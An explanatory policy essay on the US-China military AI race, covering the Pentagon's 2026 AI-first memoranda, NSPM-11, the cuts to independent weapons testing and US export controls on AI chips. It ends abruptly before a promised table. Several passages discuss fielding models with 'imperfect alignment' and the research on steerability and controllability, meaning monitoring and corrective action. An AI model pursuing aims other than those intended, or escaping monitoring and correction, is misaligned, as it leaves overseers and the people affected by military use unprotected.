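# Military competition in AI and its effects on access to compute, national models and safety work

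## The argument that AI is a military race

States are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and use it in their armed forces, and the main rivals are the United States and China. Armed forces already use AI to sift satellite images, pick targets, steer drones and predict when equipment will break down. Politicians and analysts often call this rivalry a race, and governments use that description to justify withholding computer chips from other countries, paying for national AI models and putting systems into service sooner.

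Talk of an AI race spread from 2017. That July, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By late 2019 the idea had reached American election campaigns. The presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing an AI arms race to China, and Pascal and Hwang (2019) disputed this in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. That month, according to Fortune's *Countries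 must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, the president said that America had started the AI race and would win it.

### The five steps

The argument behind this language runs as follows:

1. Better AI gives a military advantage.
2. The advantage goes to whoever has the strongest models first.
3. The strongest models depend on compute, which a government can grant or deny.
4. A state cannot rely on models that others control.
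5. Time spent on safety hands the lead to a rival.

The film-maker and technology entrepreneur Charles Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that AI gives a military advantage because no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. He adds that AI already finds targets and evades defences better than people or older software do, and that chips are now cheap enough to put capable AI inside each drone, making it less dependent on a radio link that an enemy can jam. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Johannes Späth (2026) reports that the Pentagon's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in February 2026, during the American war with Iran. In tests, a Maven cell of 20 people matched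 the speed of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Those figures measure how fast a staff can plan strikes, and fast planning does not ensure victory. Ferguson himself judges that the United States lost the Iran war, because it had too few drones and an outdated force. His verdict is open to dispute, but it is consistent with an objection in *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank: adopting AI does not necessarily bring military strength, since many difficult steps lie between software and results.

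The claim about being first concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Späth accepts it only for the United States and China. Between them, he writes, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and better frontier models help decide which country dominates. Other states can get what they need without building such models, because open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, have kept catching up with the frontier within months. This pattern raises doubts about the claim even for the United States and China, because a lead of a few months decides a contest only if the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage before the rival catches up.

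In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a single strike, because the attacker could never rehearse the operation and the defender could respond with decoys, dispersal and other means of delivery. A state with a huge lead in AI would still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack first if they fear that a rival is close to such a capability, whether or not the capability is real.

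Paul Scharre has a different objection. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that in most military revolutions the winner was the side that worked out how to use a technology, even if it didn't get the technology first or have the best version. Ferguson comes close to agreeing. He expects four things to determine military power, and calls the organisational ability to deploy AI perhaps the most important of them.

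Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and for a frontier model it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute for each request, but the total grows with use. Späth reports that, at its peak in the Iran campaign, the Pentagon's system processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, roughly the output of 80,000 heavy civilian users. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore keep a rival from training a strong model and limit how much work the rival gets out of a model it already has.

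The US government has acted on this reasoning. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the Biden administration made it easier for American firms to build data centres while restricting exports of the most advanced chips to hinder China. Such restrictions are feasible because a few firms dominate several stages of chip production. But Ferguson thinks the controls have long failed, partly because American and European companies subverted them.

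European governments are among those who believe a state cannot rely on models that someone else controls. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion programme of very large data centres for training models, and Germany's coalition agreed in 2025 to develop its own "sovereign" technology. A national model here means one that a state can keep running without permission from a foreign government or company. Späth doubts that full independence is possible for anyone except perhaps the United States and China, because every other state will depend on foreigners for some part of the chain from chips to software. He recommends that states choose and spread those dependencies carefully. The AI Now Institute notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, coined the phrase "sovereign AI" and stands to sell the hardware for it. A government that buys those chips for a national model relies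 on a foreign supplier instead of a foreign developer. This dependence is looser because installed chips keep working, but the government needs the supplier again whenever it wants more.

The Pentagon wants something similar inside the United States. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". This would be largely government-owned, with a central training site, regional centres alongside military commands, and portable units for the field. The overview justifies the request by saying that the current practice of buying chips separately wastes money, and it does not mention fear of being cut off by a supplier.

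### Safety as lost time

Ferguson also defends the last step. He argues that a pause or treaty on AI would be unwise because every state would need to comply, yet software and training data are easy to hide, so states that kept the agreement would fall behind those that cheated. The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026 applies similar logic to the armed forces' adoption of AI. This is the usual view in the national-security establishment. Scharre told TIME that he worried about accidents with military AI, but conceded that he was in a minority there because the establishment "tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

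How much time safety work takes depends on the kind. Safety work includes research, testing, safeguards and delays meant to keep an AI system from causing unintended harm or being misused. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. A developer in a hurry can cut this research short and release the model anyway. Misuse safeguards stop people from using a working model to do harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers and limit who gets access. These safeguards need not delay a release much, but they can block uses that a military customer wants. Test and evaluation, the armed forces' formal process for checking that a system works as required before and after they field it, takes time by design.

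The supposed trade-off between safety and military strength is weakest in test and evaluation. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that rigorous testing makes weapons more effective as well as safer, so the side that tests properly may end up with the stronger force. A 2019 assessment by the research organisation RAND, ordered by Congress, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications performed safely. Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is evidence that armed forces cut testing even without pressure from a rival. Scharre worries that competition will make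 them cut it further.

Researchers disagree about how much a military race worsens the risks from AI. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies already cut corners to keep up with one another, and that the damage will grow as their systems become more powerful. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees the greater danger in a long period before AGI in which neither side can judge how far the other has got. Faster development might shorten that period, but her proposal also needs openness, and racing states have good reason to hide their progress. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider smaller wars in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They call the claim that fighting pushes armed forces towards less aligned systems plausible but highly conditional. The effect depends on two things that nobody has measured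 well: how much safety measures reduce speed and capability, and how strongly commanders prefer weapons that behave predictably.

### Arms race, finish line and security dilemma

People use the word "race" for situations that call for different policies. In an arms race, rivals build up their militaries unusually fast in response to each other. Britain and Germany did this before the First World War, when each responded to the other's warships by building more of its own. An arms race has no point at which one side wins, and it can use up a great deal of money without changing the balance of power.

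In a race to a finish line, whoever gets there first gains an advantage that the others cannot quickly undo. The scientists of the Manhattan Project believed they were in such a race with Germany for the atomic bomb. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was far behind, but the project carried on.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen without a surge in spending or a finish line. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped push Germany to develop its own, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without much military gain for either.

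Hurrying makes sense if the race has a finish line and the prize is real. In a security dilemma, hurrying may only make the rival hurry too. The claims that whoever builds the strongest models first gains the advantage, and that time spent on safety is time lost, both depend heavily on there being a finish line. This is why so much of the dispute is about AGI and whether it would be decisive.

### Does the competition meet the definition?

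Scharre argues that the rivalry over military AI is a security dilemma and does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses the definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979, under which an arms race is abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more comparable nations, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, growth exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 20 or 25 per cent.

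Scharre finds two mismatches between AI competition and a military race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most of the private money going into it has nothing to do with weapons. Military spending on AI was also small, with one estimate putting the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In October 2025 he still put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry to Rodriguez as an "adoption competition".

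Six months later the Pentagon asked for much more. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the whole defence request for the 2027 fiscal year 42 per cent above the current budget. Funding for the office that develops autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The Department of War overview lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about 7 per cent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. Much of this is not strictly AI, since the drone money includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The AI infrastructure, two smaller AI items and the software that lets drones work together come to about $53 billion, or just under 4 per cent of the total request, which is still well above Scharre's figure.

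Congress has not granted the $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's drone plan. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, and future bills of that kind looked unlikely enough that the increase might last only one year. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed a resolution with room for $60 billion of the $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled. A Senate committee's draft of the regular defence bill offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks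 to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides, so one American request would not meet it even if Congress granted the full amount. Some of the increase also has domestic motives. The largest block in the $350 billion is $113 billion for the defence industry, which is accompanied by talk of reviving American manufacturing. Scharre's point about spending therefore holds for money granted, but it no longer describes what the Pentagon is trying to do.

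Writers who call AI competition an arms race give different reasons, not all of them about budgets. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology and concludes that there will be many AI arms races, among many countries and some armed groups, with a blurred line between civilian and military uses. Ferguson expects the spending to come, because he thinks superpower status will require investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the mixing of civilian and military AI makes the race harder to stop, because inspectors could not verify a limit without seeing a rival's military and economic secrets. Even Scharre allows for an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, as between predator and prey, where each side automates more because the other has.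 Much of the disagreement is about terminology, but the practical dispute is over what governments do once they adopt the term.

### What race language does

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can bring one about. A government that hears its rival speak of winning has reason to speed up, spend less time on safety and trust talks less, and its response then confirms the rival's fears. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs likewise identified the main danger as the perception of a race, which would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems. Scharre accordingly advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race. The mechanism is plausible, and formal models of races produce a version of it, but it is hard to isolate in practice because leaders who talk of a race usually have other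 reasons to hurry. Russian commanders, for example, would worry about Ukraine's drones even if no one spoke of a race.

The AI Now Institute argues that the language of a race benefits large American AI companies, which win state support and can present calls for regulation as harmful to the national interest. The institute says that opponents of a federal data protection law, of antitrust reforms in 2022 and of an AI accountability bill all used the supposed race with China as a central argument. This is evidence of how companies use the argument, but it does not establish whether the argument is true. The companies do not all benefit, because concern about China also led to the export restrictions that closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle, which sells data-centre services.

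*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at Cambridge, offers the less pointed explanation that people mistake a fight between companies for one between countries. The leading AI firms are American and Chinese, and their fight for market share is close to zero-sum. According to the essay, the mistake does the most harm in other countries, whose governments come to think they must pick a side when they would do better to find out which foreign chips, data and models their economies depend on.

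## The Pentagon's 2026 orders to adopt AI faster

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he assumes that countries will be racing each other in military AI for as long as anyone can foresee, and concludes that "speed wins". He claims that the United States already leads. The unclassified text does not name China or any other rival, or estimate how large the lead is or how quickly a delay would eliminate it.

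### What the January memorandum ordered

Hegseth launched seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Each project had six months to give its future users a demonstration, and every service and command had to name at least three more projects to follow soon after. The Pentagon's chief AI office ranks all of them by speed and impact. Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not on errors or accidents.

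He also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. He argues that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so staying with an old one carries risks too. That is a fair argument for office work, where someone can usually catch a wrong answer before it does harm, but a weaker one for planning strikes. A new model can fail in ways that its predecessor did not, so testers would have to start again with each release.

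A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to eliminate "blockers" in areas including hiring, contracting, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing itself among the obstacles, although the sentence could also be read as targeting only obstacles that hold up testing.

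The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that federal law requires for major weapons. But this limit does not cover the Pentagon's internal policies, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of the department's guidelines for responsible AI and even parts of its directive on autonomous weapons.

Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Developers normally attach a usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with a model. Under the new wording, only the law would restrict how the armed forces use a model, and the government's lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its restrictions, and the dispute influenced the presidential memorandum that followed in June.

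### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. If he means it as AI researchers do, he is telling the armed forces to accept models that may pursue the wrong aims. In government, the word more often means agreement between departments, plans and policies, in which case he is telling officials not to wait for full agreement.

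The bureaucratic reading fits Hegseth's other statements better. He used almost the same sentence in a speech at SpaceX that month, after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Elsewhere in the memorandum, "align" always has its everyday sense, as when he orders existing AI guidance to align with his directives. But the memorandum is about AI models, and an AI office's staff would know the technical meaning. Hegseth may have meant both senses, or may not have thought about the difference.

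The two readings have similar implications for safety work. The committees that slow a project down include the people who test it and review its risks, so an official who stops waiting for agreement may also stop waiting for tests and reviews. But only the technical reading would make the sentence a decision to tolerate misaligned models, and there is little evidence for that reading.

### The presidential memorandum of June

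On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. He cites competition as a reason for haste, arguing that rivals have kept deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier administrations slowed American adoption with bureaucracy. He promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage over any adversary and orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".

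NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger regulation of government AI, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, subjected high-impact uses to extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dangerously dependent on single vendors.

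The new rules on vendors address that dependence by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Commanders have good reason to want the approval requirement, because without it a developer might switch off a model in the middle of an operation. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in a fielded model would also need approval before withdrawing or changing it. The delay would depend partly on how quickly officials could assess the developer's warning.

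Alongside these rules the memorandum sets duties that pull towards caution. Agencies must put AI systems through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for doing this, and a further 120-day order called for a joint strategy on managing AI risks. Agencies must also give priority to research on four properties, which NSPM-11 defines as follows:

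- Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

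Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment. If Hegseth used "alignment" in its technical sense in January, then in June the president ordered research on a problem that Hegseth had told the armed forces to tolerate. A government can field imperfect models while paying for research to improve them. But the order to make models available took effect immediately, while the research depends on money from Congress and has no deadline.

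### How supporters and critics read NSPM-11

Some of the mildest assessments came from people who had worked on earlier policy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era rules, finds more continuity than change. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in an analysis written with Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. The government cannot build frontier models itself, he reasons, so it needs quick access to several companies' models and its own means of checking them. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract.

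This could be the stronger arrangement, because a large customer can refuse to buy a model that fails. It also makes safety depend on the agencies' own testers, and Nguyen accepts that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz approves of the language on accountability but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to put it into practice.

Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's first large AI programme, Project Maven, told reporters that NSPM-11 was not a dramatic break and that it emphasised the right things about testing and control. He also warned in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, said in the same article that the vendor rules would matter only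 once officials had written them into individual contracts. Giovanni Rocco, writing for an advocacy group, was more positive. He welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

*Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 gives only lip service to civil liberties and offers no framework to replace Biden's. Trump did order a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. But he cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, so agencies could be without the old bans and minimum practices for up to three months even if the new policy arrived on time.

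The optimists and critics disagree largely because the optimists rely on the document's requirements to test and control AI, while the critics focus on what it removed. Most of those requirements are for agencies to write further policies and methods, so their value depends on what the agencies produced.

### The overdue rules on autonomous weapons

The most closely watched item was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Biden administration's revision lengthened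 the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out. Regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and Horowitz notes that the Pentagon had already planned an update. Shanahan thought three months was enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

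The directive's reach depends on its definitions. It exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, which leaves room for dispute over whether it covers software that finds and ranks targets but does not fire. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wants the Pentagon to treat the whole software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms. Widening or narrowing the definitions would change how much AI falls under the directive's testing rules, even if its wording on human judgment stayed the same.

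The deadline passed without a published revision. *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, cited a Washington Post story of 26 September in reporting that the new directive was still not public. None appears to have been published by early December. Officials may have finished a version without releasing it, and a late rewrite may be more careful. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 policy still applies, including its testing requirement.

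The only hint of the revision's direction is a reported change to a United Nations text on autonomous weapons. According to the same Segye Ilbo article, anonymous sources told the Post that American and Russian diplomats had reworked the text that September, removing requirements that such weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The Post noted that the deleted passages resembled parts of the existing American directive. This is weak evidence about what the Pentagon will do, because a government can oppose an international rule and still keep a similar one at home.

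Congress has meanwhile begun to write its own rules, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved them. If they became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

The Pentagon has been quicker to organise the forces that will use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memorandum of 30 November and reported its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The planners write that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate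 the authorities he already has.

NSPM-11's other deadlines fell at about the same time, with the compute roadmap due on 3 September and the testing methods on 3 October. It is unclear whether the agencies delivered either on time. The methods could have been delivered without being published, because they go first to White House officials for review, at whatever level of classification they need, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate".

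At least one safeguard did take effect that autumn. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported on an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. The code must go through reviews and security tests like those for human-written code, and a person must approve any change that affects safety or security. The rule covers how software is written, not how a targeting model should behave, but it shows that the Pentagon can promote AI as a way to work faster and still insist on human review.

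### GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's data centres

GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, is the part of the January programme most visibly in use. Hegseth wants it to serve all three million of the Pentagon's civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), it had been open to all six armed services since December 2025, at first with a government version of Google's Gemini. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, estimated that it could draft his annual report to Congress in 5 hours, compared with 200 hours for his staff.

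This kind of paperwork is not directly involved in combat, and there is a strong case for adopting AI quickly for many such tasks. Mistakes still matter because Congress depends on these reports to oversee the Pentagon. A platform for every level of classification will also reach staff who plan operations, where the same model's errors would have different consequences.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet. The agreements give the armed forces a choice of suppliers, but as Nguyen observes, the national security agencies still run on infrastructure they do not own.

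In January, Hegseth promised to put "substantial resources" into compute, from data centres to equipment in the field, but he did not name a sum. He expected to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, and from a science computing platform that the administration is building under its Genesis Mission programme. NSPM-11 went further and asked for a plan to commission high-security computing facilities for the next generation of AI systems. The plan should also include a test range for national security uses of AI, so some of the new capacity could serve safety work.

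All of this depends on appropriations, and the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure relied on the stalled reconciliation bill. That autumn, the programme therefore still consisted of orders and a funding request, while companies' models ran on classified networks.

### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon had far fewer independent testers than two years before, while the White House was adding testing requirements. After scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The office reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the services that want a weapon do not control the office's findings.

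On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Accounts of its earlier size differ because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including 82 civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The limit of 30 is a cut of 63 to 76 per cent in civilian numbers, depending on the starting figure.

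Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. The 30 civilians and 15 military staff in Hegseth's order also add up to 45, so the September figure may include military staff and reflect no recovery.

Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. According to GAO findings quoted in a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), this cut testers off for about two months from a central store of test data that a non-profit institute managed for them.

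GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the reorganisation, and Military Times reported the main figures. The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the staff cuts. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track buying process, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use this and other fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

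GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify a weapon that had reached them with a fault that DOT&E would otherwise have caught, but a smaller testing office is also less likely to find and record such faults. The public can also check less of its work. According to the letter from members of Congress, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

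Hegseth said that these cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that hindered the Pentagon from deploying systems "rapidly and effectively". He did not cite the AI race as a reason, and the cuts came more than seven months before the January memorandum and affected the testing of all kinds of weapons. In November 2025 he explained his reasoning more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept that some of the equipment the Pentagon buys will fail if troops get working equipment sooner. In his January memorandum, he applied the same ranking of risks to AI.

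Hegseth has since turned this into procedure for defences against drones. Under an order of 28 September, commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change has created new risk. The order keeps testing as a basis for approval, and accepting another service's sound test results saves time with little downside. The limit on repeat reviews would be harder to apply to AI models that change every few months, because officials would have to decide each time whether an update was a material change.

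The Pentagon can test faster without testing less. In an earlier review of its testing policies, GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds and using digital copies of weapons. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part. According to the Office of Senator Warren, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026. These methods would serve Hegseth's aims better than simply cutting testing, because involving testers early leaves less to redo later.

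The reorganisation also closed the DOT&E unit for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Another GAO report, dated 14 October 2026, drew on a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets on the battlefield, according to KJZZ. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 responsible AI tenets, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring in use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, although NSPM-11 defines controllability partly as the ability to monitor.

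Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The evidence of a staffing shortage is stronger. The division that helps teams apply the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

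Congress may give the testing of autonomous weapons to another body. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would be close to drone operators and could report faults to them quickly. But they would also work for a commander whose task is to get drones into service, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid when it made DOT&E independent.

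## US controls on the export of AI chips

The Department of Commerce is responsible for slowing China's use of AI while the Pentagon speeds up its own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The controls have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. They rest on the claim that a government can deny a rival compute, which can now be checked against four years of experience.

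### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using it to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also cited the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on AI models, which it said could improve the design and use of advanced weapons.

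The 2022 rule applies to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Officials said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes it hard to tell what a product is for. A control on the chip itself doesn't depend on the seller knowing how the buyer plans to use it. The Bureau reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them by default. Companion rules restricted exports of the machines China needs to make its own advanced chips.

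The 2023 rule extended the controls to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operated. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Bureau would normally approve sales to most of those countries unless the buyer was Chinese-owned.

### The performance threshold

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do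 about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long.

Manufacturers often advertise the speed a chip reaches when it can skip zeros in the data, which is double its speed without skipping. Only the lower speed counts under the rule. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its H100, so the speed that counts is 1,979 trillion, and the score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The table shows the same calculation for the server versions of six Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

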